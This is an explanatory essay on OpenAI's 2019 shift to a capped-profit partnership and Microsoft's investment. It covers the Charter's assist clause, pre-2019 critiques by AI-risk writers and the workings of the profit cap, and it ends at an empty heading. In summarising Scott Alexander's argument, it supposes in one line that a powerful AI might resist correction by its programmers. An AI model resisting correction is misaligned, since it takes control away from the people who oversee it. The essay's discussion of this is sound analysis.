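# OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit restructuring and Microsoft investment, and the response of AI-risk critics

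## What OpenAI was and what it changed in 2019

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors but capped their returns. The original charity, OpenAI Nonprofit, kept control through its board. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. The capped-profit structure lasted, with changes, until October 2025, when OpenAI converted the company into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) whose ordinary shares have no cap on returns.

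People who feared a catastrophe from advanced AI had been arguing about OpenAI since the month it opened. According to one account, the events of 2019 shifted these critics' complaints from openness to commerce and racing. In the same account, they also foresaw the conflict between board and investors that broke out in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Testing either claim requires knowing what OpenAI had promised, and when.

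### The promises of December 2015

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, announced the laboratory on 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They reasoned that a laboratory without shareholders could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs. They and other funders, including Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Musk contributed $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

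The founders promised somewhat less openness than the press reported. They said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents it obtained. Fortune (2015) reported without qualification that any advances would become public.

The sentence in which the founders hoped to see AI spread as broadly and evenly as possible appears in two versions. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, the sentence ends "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from OpenAI's own page and from the quotation in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015), which appeared two days after the launch. Perhaps both versions circulated from the start. The difference matters a little because wide distribution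 was what early AI-risk critics attacked.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still included the phrase about financial return in the charity's mission statement, four years after OpenAI began taking investors. OpenAI dropped the phrase in its return for 2024.

### Why OpenAI said it needed billions

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk by email that large computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less than ideas. By the summer of 2017, when OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, he had changed his mind. He now attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and thought a laboratory without a big cluster could no longer keep up. In July he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors (the chips that train neural networks) to 5,000. The equipment would have cost at most $12 million, but he expected spending to grow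 exponentially each year and guessed that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware.

OpenAI (2024) published the emails while Musk was suing it, so one party to the dispute chose what to show. OPB reported that a judge dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. The dismissal did not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

The founders spent much of 2017 negotiating over a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, the talks failed because Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the chief executive role. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) attributed his departure to a potential conflict with Tesla's AI work, while Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* attributes it to his failure to persuade the others to merge with Tesla or create a for-profit under his lead.

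Investment already looked easier to get than donations. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that there was an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. He wrote in the same email that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because the moral high ground was its biggest tool.

OpenAI publicly explained its restructuring on 11 March 2019. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping staff. It knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. It also wanted to offer employees something like startup equity, apparently because pay was almost the only reason it was losing people, according to Brockman's email from the year before.

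In December 2018 Altman had told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth, so it does not appear to have faced a funding emergency. But Altman had much larger spending in mind. In October 2019 he said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, compared this with the $4.6 billion a year that United Way, a very large American charity, reports raising.

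The March 2019 announcement barely mentions competition as a reason for the change. But competition comes up throughout the private correspondence, where Musk kept warning that Google would leave OpenAI behind. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, also emphasizes it, arguing that without more capital, far richer companies with no commitment to safe AI would have overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI wrote the letter to defend a further restructuring, but its point about cost seems sound. By OpenAI's figures, its language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

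Whether OpenAI had to keep up at all is harder to settle. If a good outcome depends on having a safety-minded laboratory at the frontier, then OpenAI more or less had to raise billions. But for someone who thinks another frontier laboratory makes things worse, rising costs are a reason to do something else.

### The legal form and the chain of control

Under American law, a nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it must spend its money on its stated purpose and cannot pass profits to founders or backers. OpenAI Nonprofit, whose legal name is OpenAI Inc., is a charity, and gifts to it are tax-deductible, as ProPublica's *Openai Inc* records. It cannot sell shares, so donors get no financial return however well the research goes.

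A limited partnership has two kinds of partner. The general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. The limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits, but they ordinarily do not manage the business and can lose no more than they put in. OpenAI made its investors and employees limited partners and gave the charity the general partner's role. It capped the limited partners' returns (at 100 times the investment for the first round), and anything above the cap belonged to the charity.

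A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Its two main parts are loyalty, which forbids directors to serve themselves at the beneficiary's expense, and care, which requires them to make informed, attentive decisions. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. For OpenAI's charity, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the duty as owed to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity's board for neglecting them, so enforcement falls mostly to state attorneys general.

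In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI described the charity itself as the general partner. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a tax filing that covers 2021, shows a company between the charity and the partnership. OpenAI Inc. controls OpenAI GP LLC, which controls OpenAI LP. Lawyers often add such a company so that the parent isn't liable for the partnership's debts. It changed little about who was in charge, because whoever controlled the charity's board controlled the general partner, and through it the business. In the same year's filing, OpenAI said that the partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of maximizing profits.

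From March 2019, OpenAI used the name "OpenAI" for the partnership, which then had around 100 employees. The charity governed the partnership and kept some educational and policy programmes.

### The Charter and its assist clause

OpenAI wrote in 2019 that the partnership's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the Charter, a one-page statement of principles from April 2018. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it meant losing their whole stake.

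The Charter states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This duty is legally odd, since humanity cannot sue a board, but it clearly ranks humanity above investors.

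OpenAI also retreated from openness in the Charter, ten months before it held back a model. It was publishing most of its research in 2018, but it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

The best-known passage is the assist clause. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and assist it instead. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if investors got little or nothing, which is probably why some writers call the promise "merge and assist".

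The clause leaves nearly every judgement to OpenAI, including whether a rival has the right values, whether it takes safety seriously enough, and how close it is to building AGI. Two laboratories that distrusted each other could both adopt the clause and never act on it. It also appears alongside a principle of technical leadership, under which OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. To follow both, OpenAI would have to stay at the front of AI development until the clause required it to stop competing. Even so, the clause was an unusual thing to ask investors to accept, and OpenAI later counted it among its safeguards in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

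Its current status is unclear. Delaware's attorney general required the new company to use the Charter's principles as a condition of the 2025 recapitalization, according to Delaware News (2025), and California required the company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the conversion, welcomed this but noted that the clause was not in the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have legal force.

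In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles but included no promise to step aside. Altman wrote only that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the promise was gone. That conclusion may be premature, since the agreements with the two states still stand. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) called on OpenAI to confirm whether it still held to the promise.

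### The order of events

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text in fluent English, and withholds the full version for fear of misuse.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces OpenAI LP.
- 22 July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.
- June 2020: OpenAI launches its first commercial product, an interface through which developers can use its language models for a fee.
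- End of 2020: Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, and several colleagues leave. They go on to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Less than a month separates GPT-2 from OpenAI LP. Anyone who changed their mind about OpenAI in the spring of 2019 had a decision about secrecy and a decision about money to react to at once, and it takes some care to tell which one moved them. (Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced.)

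OpenAI's position on commercial products also changed quickly. In March 2019 it was working only on new technology, not on commercial products. In July, when announcing the Microsoft deal, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but said that doing so would change its focus and that it would license some technology instead. It released the paid interface eleven months later.

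### Who the critics were

AI-risk critics thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and faulted OpenAI for making one more likely. Many were philosophers, bloggers or staff of small institutes rather than mainstream machine-learning researchers. A well-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The critics took the prospect of AGI more seriously than most academics did, so they cared a lot about who was building it and how fast.

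Machine-learning academics who objected to hype believed nearly the opposite. In October 2019, Vanian quoted Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, calling OpenAI "this weird Silicon Valley vanity project". These critics thought that OpenAI oversold its results, and several experts thought AGI was at least decades away. On that view, a race to build AGI is mostly a waste of money.

Advocates of openness wanted OpenAI to release more of its code and models. They were loudest in February 2019, over GPT-2, and some were academics who suspected that OpenAI's secrecy was a form of hype. AI-risk critics who worried about openness wanted OpenAI to release less. A 2019 complaint that OpenAI had stopped being open is therefore poor evidence of what AI-risk critics thought, even if it mentions Microsoft.

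Some people who worried about AI risk helped found, fund or govern OpenAI. Musk, who had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, co-founded it and later sued it for abandoning its nonprofit roots while he was running a competitor. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who pays for research on AI risk, began donating to OpenAI in February 2018. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the same research, sat on the nonprofit's board when it created OpenAI LP.

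## What critics objected to before 2019

While OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, AI-risk critics mainly objected that publishing its research would give dangerous knowledge to careless people, and that doing good research would push its rivals to hurry. The same people often made both complaints, but publishing less would address only the first.

### Alexander's case against openness

*Should AI Be Open?* (2015) appeared six days after OpenAI's launch. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was criticising an interview in which Altman went further than the launch announcement and said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Alexander imagined a group of financial and intellectual elites in the 1920s who were so afraid of one country monopolising the atomic bomb that they hired physicists to work on the problem. The physicists found a bomb that anyone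 could build from car parts, but that would destroy a hemisphere if built slightly wrong, and the elites sent instructions to every household.

His argument has three premises:

1. AI may improve very suddenly, which Alexander called a "hard takeoff". Evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, then only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Once researchers understand the basic principles, going from animal-level to superhuman AI might mostly be a matter of adding hardware.
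2. Making an AI safe is harder than making it powerful. Computers do what programmers tell them, which is often different from what the programmers meant, and a powerful enough system might resist correction. A careful developer therefore has to spend years on testing that a careless one can skip.
3. Sharing removes the careful developer's lead. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests until he is confident, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, so the hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. If Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and start the machine while Dr. Good is still testing.

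Alexander granted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. People would then have many roughly equal systems, and the main worry would be who owned them. His objection therefore depended largely on a hard takeoff. Bill Hibbard (2016) disputed that premise in a direct reply to Alexander, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, and wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. People who worked on AI safety did not all side with Alexander either. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement among them and thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI.

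### Bostrom on the leader's margin

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had persuaded many people to take AI risk seriously, treated the subject more carefully. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) first appeared as a technical report and was published in a journal in 2017. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

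If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Bostrom considered a case where making a system safe takes six months after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with only a month's lead has to let a rival pass, and if the field is large enough, at least one rival will probably go ahead without the safeguards. The same problem arises when safety measures hurt performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can choose the safe one.

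Musk and Altman had hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this, arguing that systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and that competition among many humans had done little to protect the other hominid species.

This version of the argument seems to require fewer assumptions than Alexander's. It could hold even if AI improved gradually, as long as safety work slowed developers down or reduced performance near the end of the race, and the leader was only slightly ahead. It also applies to much more than publishing. Bostrom, who had helped write a formal model of AI racing, worried about how close the competitors were, and a well-funded new laboratory could catch up without sharing anything.

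In 2016, Bostrom thought an AI project might start open and close later, and he did not conclude that OpenAI should stop publishing. If dangerous AI was a long way off, present-day results would have spread by the time it arrived anyway. But he pointed out that one reason for openness was to stop a small group from keeping the benefits of AI to itself, and a policy that OpenAI could reverse at the critical moment would not guarantee this. He also thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, and that outsiders might notice dangers that a laboratory's own staff missed.

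### Open Philanthropy's grant and the board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would grant OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and relatively little from the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organizations explicitly trying to build transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, best fit that description. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. This is a reasonable case for working closely with OpenAI, but it assumes that OpenAI would be at the frontier whether or not Open Philanthropy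 helped.

The grant page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

### Hoffman's two arguments

In April 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI had increased the danger from AI with money that worried donors had given to reduce it.

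Hoffman also argued that competition from OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been on its own. Before OpenAI existed, he wrote, DeepMind was the standout laboratory, with enough of a lead to stop and check its work before doing anything really dangerous. Once OpenAI became a credible close competitor, both laboratories had a reason to skip steps, because each would worry that the other might release something unsafe first and would trust itself more than its rival.

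He argued against openness separately and more briefly. By sharing its results, he said, OpenAI was helping other groups become close competitors too, and some of them might care less about safety than DeepMind did. He referred readers to Alexander and Bostrom for the details.

The race argument would still apply if OpenAI stopped publishing. One commenter remarked at the time that Hoffman's points did not seem to rely much on openness. The argument doesn't depend on profit either, since Hoffman was writing about a charity with no shareholders, two years before OpenAI LP. Alexander had worried about racing even earlier, but he saw OpenAI as a response to the race, while Hoffman saw it as a cause. People in the field had told Alexander in 2015 that competition was heating up, and he guessed that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people trying to get some safety research done in time.

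Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's work was very relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he expected OpenAI to do harm by drawing money, talent and attention away from groups that studied the long-run problem, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By his count, the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants put together. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy announced $3.75 million for MIRI over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*), an eighth of what OpenAI got.

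A second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), disputed the idea that Open Philanthropy had got a bargain. Some people had pointed out that $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman inferred that OpenAI must want something other than money, and that what it really got in exchange for the board seat was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Hoffman argued that newcomers deciding where to give would take the grant as a sign of consensus that OpenAI was good for safety.

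One commenter objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed anyone's endorsement. Another doubted that Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only 3% of OpenAI's funding, because donors had pledged a billion dollars but might not have paid it. The doubt was justified, since OpenAI later put the nonprofit's donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, which would make $30 million about a fifth of the total. Hoffman had also covered this case, arguing that if the money mattered, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that increased the risk.

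A later discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, describes Altman's attitude at the time as closer to a friendly invitation than a sale. One participant says that Karnofsky pressed the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to know what would have happened without him.

### The replies

Several readers thought Hoffman had blamed the wrong laboratory. Andrew Schreiber agreed that an arms race was coming but wrote that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had done far more than OpenAI to start it. AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won 60 straight games against other professionals. Go is very important in Korea, Japan and China, and Schreiber expected their governments to respond with bigger supercomputers. Another commenter said AlphaGo had directly prompted Korean investment in AI. These comments are decent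 evidence that OpenAI didn't start the race, but they don't show how much OpenAI added to it.

Others pointed out that Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory both existed before OpenAI, and probably Microsoft's and Baidu's did too. This is probably the more damaging reply, because Hoffman's argument depends on DeepMind having had a lead that OpenAI took away. If four other laboratories were close behind, there was little lead to lose. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance, but added that Open Philanthropy also seemed to regard DeepMind as the only other serious player.

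Hoffman also posted *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on the forum LessWrong, where one reader thought the race to fear was between secret American and Chinese government projects, which would go ahead even if OpenAI merged with DeepMind. Another replied that a settlement is still easier to negotiate among fewer contenders.

Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI and had once shared a house with Hoffman, gave the fullest answer. He agreed that, other things equal, adding a group makes coordination harder, but he thought Hoffman had overstated the effect. A sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer might make coordination easier. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and expected Google and DeepMind to do something destructive, would really leave them to it because an extra competitor is bad in general. OpenAI's founders had reasoned in much the same way. In May 2015 Altman told Musk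 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Christiano thought the real disagreement was whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to a good outcome. If so, a second strong laboratory might be worth the added pressure, but otherwise Hoffman's argument held. Hoffman did not want to rely on private assurances of that commitment, and wrote that "winks by insiders" were worth little compared with institutional incentives.

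Christiano also conceded that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. Sarah Constantin, another commenter, worried that OpenAI's prominence would lead people to mistake the easier parts of alignment for the whole problem. She also thought the grant looked like nepotism from outside, because some of the people involved lived together. A friend of Amodei's replied that the other big laboratories belonged to companies or governments and so could not take donations. If that is right, a charity worried about AI risk could get a seat through a grant only because OpenAI was a nonprofit.

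### How the openness complaint weakened

Many of Hoffman's readers thought the openness complaint was already out of date. One wrote that everybody close to OpenAI agreed it was open "in name only". Others noted that Sutskever and Brockman had publicly said they would not release dangerous work, and that DeepMind also published a great deal. Hoffman stood by the complaint because Musk was still telling audiences that AI should be democratised, and Hoffman thought critics should take an organisation's public promises literally.

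Emails released years later show that the readers were largely right. In November 2015, before the launch, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise human safety. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI could be very dangerous, according to a court exhibit in Internal Tech Emails (2026). Hassabis had an interest in discouraging a competitor, but Sutskever took the argument seriously. He summarised it accurately the same day and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the result, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk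 answered "Yup".

OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted much of Alexander's conclusion 16 days after he published it, but they were slower to say so in public. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy had written that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly but was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication. OpenAI made the change official in April 2018, when it predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, and Jack Clark (2018) included the Charter in testimony to Congress that month. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, then released larger versions in stages.

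By March 2019, OpenAI had already given the critics of openness much of what they wanted, so if they complained less about openness afterwards, the restructuring was not necessarily the reason.

### Whether anyone warned about investors

None of the three main writers predicted that investors might come to steer OpenAI. It had no investors at the time, so their silence is weak evidence of what they would have thought. What they did write about corporate power was fairly relaxed. In part of his 2015 essay, Alexander argued that people worried too much about one company dominating AI, because Microsoft had once looked unstoppable and then lost ground to Apple and Google, and because governments could break up monopolies. Even Google taking over the world seemed to him much less bad than extinction. Bostrom suggested that AI developers might hold shares in one another, because a developer that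 profits from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it.

Hoffman's complaint about Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board came closest to anticipating commercial capture. He saw that a funder who pays for influence may give away more than it gets. But he was worried about OpenAI using Open Philanthropy's reputation, whereas in commercial capture the funder gains influence over the laboratory.

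Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies the ethics of automation, raised a more general doubt the week OpenAI launched. In remarks carried by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), he asked who would define a good outcome for humanity, noted that some of OpenAI's backers were known libertarians, and said that removing the profit motive would not remove every danger. He was concerned about the donors' values and did not discuss what would happen if the profit motive returned.

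The plainest warnings about money came privately from Musk. In November 2015 he objected to paying the nonprofit's researchers partly in stock from Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm that Altman ran, because it would muddy their incentives. He suggested an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit instead. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of cloud computing for $10 million if OpenAI would promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that the proposal made him feel nauseous, GeekWire reports, and Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the condition. In a September 2017 exchange published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Musk refused to keep funding what might become someone else's start-up. He was not a neutral critic of commercial control, since he was seeking majority equity for himself in the same negotiations.

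OpenAI itself acknowledged the risk of conflicts of interest eleven months before it offered employees and stakeholders a share of the profits. In its Charter, it said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among both groups that could compromise broad benefit.

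## How the profit cap worked and what became of it

The cap on returns was OpenAI's most concrete measure for addressing the conflict between money and mission. Any returns above the cap would go to OpenAI Nonprofit. The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round of investors, which included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Later investors would each negotiate a cap in advance. OpenAI expected these caps to be lower because the risk would fall as it made progress. It also warned that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes".

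### A worked example

Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 1% of the company, and no later share sale ever dilutes that stake. With a cap of 100 times, the investor can receive at most $1 billion, so:

investor's payout = the smaller of (1% of the company's value) and ($1 billion)

"Value" here means everything the company eventually pays out to its owners. A valuation in a funding round is a guess at that sum.

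| Company's value | Value of the 1% stake | Investor gets | Nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

Until the company is worth $100 billion, the investor gains a cent from every extra dollar of value, as in an ordinary company. Above that, the investor gains nothing further. Dilution raises the threshold, so if later share sales cut the stake to 0.5%, the investor doesn't reach the cap until the company is worth $200 billion.

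A lower multiple does not necessarily make a cap tighter. An investor who buys in at a $30 billion valuation with a cap of 6 times reaches the cap when the company is worth $180 billion, while the first investor, with a cap of 100 times, reached it at $100 billion.

### Whether 100 times restrained anything

When OpenAI announced the rule, TechCrunch also used the example of $10 million turning into $1 billion, and remarked that people could see the structure as "limited" in name only. It suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have been enough. That July, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in an email that Microsoft's cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

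The sceptics were right about ordinary business decisions. As the company in the example grows from $1 billion to $100 billion, it has to decide what to sell, what to charge and how long to test each model before release. Its investor wants the same from those decisions as any other shareholder.

Even a cap of 100 times could matter. OpenAI's implied value reached $500 billion in October 2025 and, according to The Next Web, $852 billion in 2026. At either valuation, most of the stake in the example would belong to the nonprofit.

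Altman seems to have intended the cap to remove the profit motive once OpenAI had built something like AGI, rather than to restrain everyday commerce. In *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said the incentive for unlimited profit had made OpenAI nervous, particularly with very powerful AI. He thought a company with such a system would find the cap "somewhat trivial to hit". That purpose is coherent, but it leaves the profit motive at full strength while OpenAI decides how to build AGI and how much to spend on safety.

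The legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that caps do much even then. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, he argues that a cap only influences investors who mainly want a financial return on their shares. Big technology companies often invest for other reasons, such as early access to new technology or a market for their own products, and they can profit through commercial contracts that no cap covers. Microsoft fits this description. In the same July 2019 email, Hood pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling it cloud computing than from its capped return.

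Weiss also argues that caps can make investors too cautious about money. An investor with little left to gain has little reason to give up value today for a larger gain later, as stricter safety standards often require. This effect would be weak while the company was worth much less than the threshold. Near the threshold, the cap could also favor safety, because an investor who has almost reached it has no reason to back a reckless launch that might double the company's value or ruin it.

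### Whether most of the value would go to humanity

OpenAI defended the high multiple by saying that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. A few months later, it told Fortune that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

This holds only for enormous successes. In the example, the nonprofit gets more than half of the stake's value once the company is worth over $200 billion, and 99% at $10 trillion. If OpenAI had become a very successful software company worth $80 billion, the nonprofit would have got nothing from that stake.

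The actual terms were less favorable to the nonprofit than the example suggests. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's lawsuit, wrote in a January 2026 ruling that the partnership's total cap was "north of $250 billion" and that the partners had to receive that much before the nonprofit shared in what remained (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). The nonprofit would therefore have received more than half of all payouts only if they totaled more than $500 billion.

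The judge gave the $250 billion figure in her account of 2019, but it may describe a later stage. Deal documents seen by Fortune (2023) put Microsoft's maximum at $92 billion and the maximum for venture capitalists then buying employees' shares at $150 billion, a total of $242 billion. Under the same documents, some early partners would first get their original investment back, and then 75% of profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its own investment.

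OpenAI's promise covered value "monetary or otherwise", which presumably includes the benefits people get from using its products. These benefits could be very large, but they would exist without a cap. The cap only directed money to one charity, so its value to humanity also depended on that charity spending it well.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, made a related proposal that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits. A shorter conference paper (O'Keefe, 2020) counted profits as a windfall if a company could not have earned them without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to repairing harm done by the AI that earned it. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead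 author, gave a contact address at OpenAI, so the proposal and OpenAI's profit cap were not developed entirely independently.

The Windfall Clause depends on how much a company earns, whereas OpenAI's cap depended on how much each investor had put in. An early investor in an ordinary start-up can make 100 times their money without any breakthrough in AI, and someone who invests $10 billion with a cap of 6 times can collect $60 billion before the cap applies. The cap was stricter in one respect, because everything above it went to the nonprofit, while a company under the Windfall Clause would keep part of its windfall. Rivals could also sign a Windfall Clause together, so that none would lose investors to the others because of it, but OpenAI adopted its cap alone.

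Both ideas rely on companies making the promise before anyone knows which of them will win, when promising away an improbable fortune costs very little. As the fortune becomes more likely, the promise becomes more expensive and the company has more reason to get out of it. OpenAI's cap is probably the closest thing to a real test of such a promise, and OpenAI abandoned it after six and a half years.

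### What Microsoft's cap was

In July 2019, OpenAI told Kahn that Microsoft was not part of the first round and declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. Many later accounts nevertheless give Microsoft the first-round cap of 100 times its investment. Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, gave that figure to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in the 2024 interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. In 2026, the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* implied the same by describing a limit of 100 times and then naming Microsoft as one of the first investors.

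The January 2026 ruling settles the question. The judge took these terms from the investment agreements and treated them as undisputed:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising from 2025 | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

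The total matches the documents that Fortune saw in 2023 and a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to the company's board in January of that year. It equals the sum of the three caps, so it was the most Microsoft could get under the initial terms, though Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a target. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

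So the multiple of 100 applied to only a small part of the money. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of the capital that partners had contributed, which leaves about $176 million from everyone else. Even if all of that came from the first round, its investors could have collected at most about $18 billion. Microsoft's share of the capital later reached 98%, according to testimony reported by GeekWire. Microsoft accepted a multiple of 20 four months after TechCrunch suggested that this might be enough to attract investors.

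### How the cap fell and then began to rise

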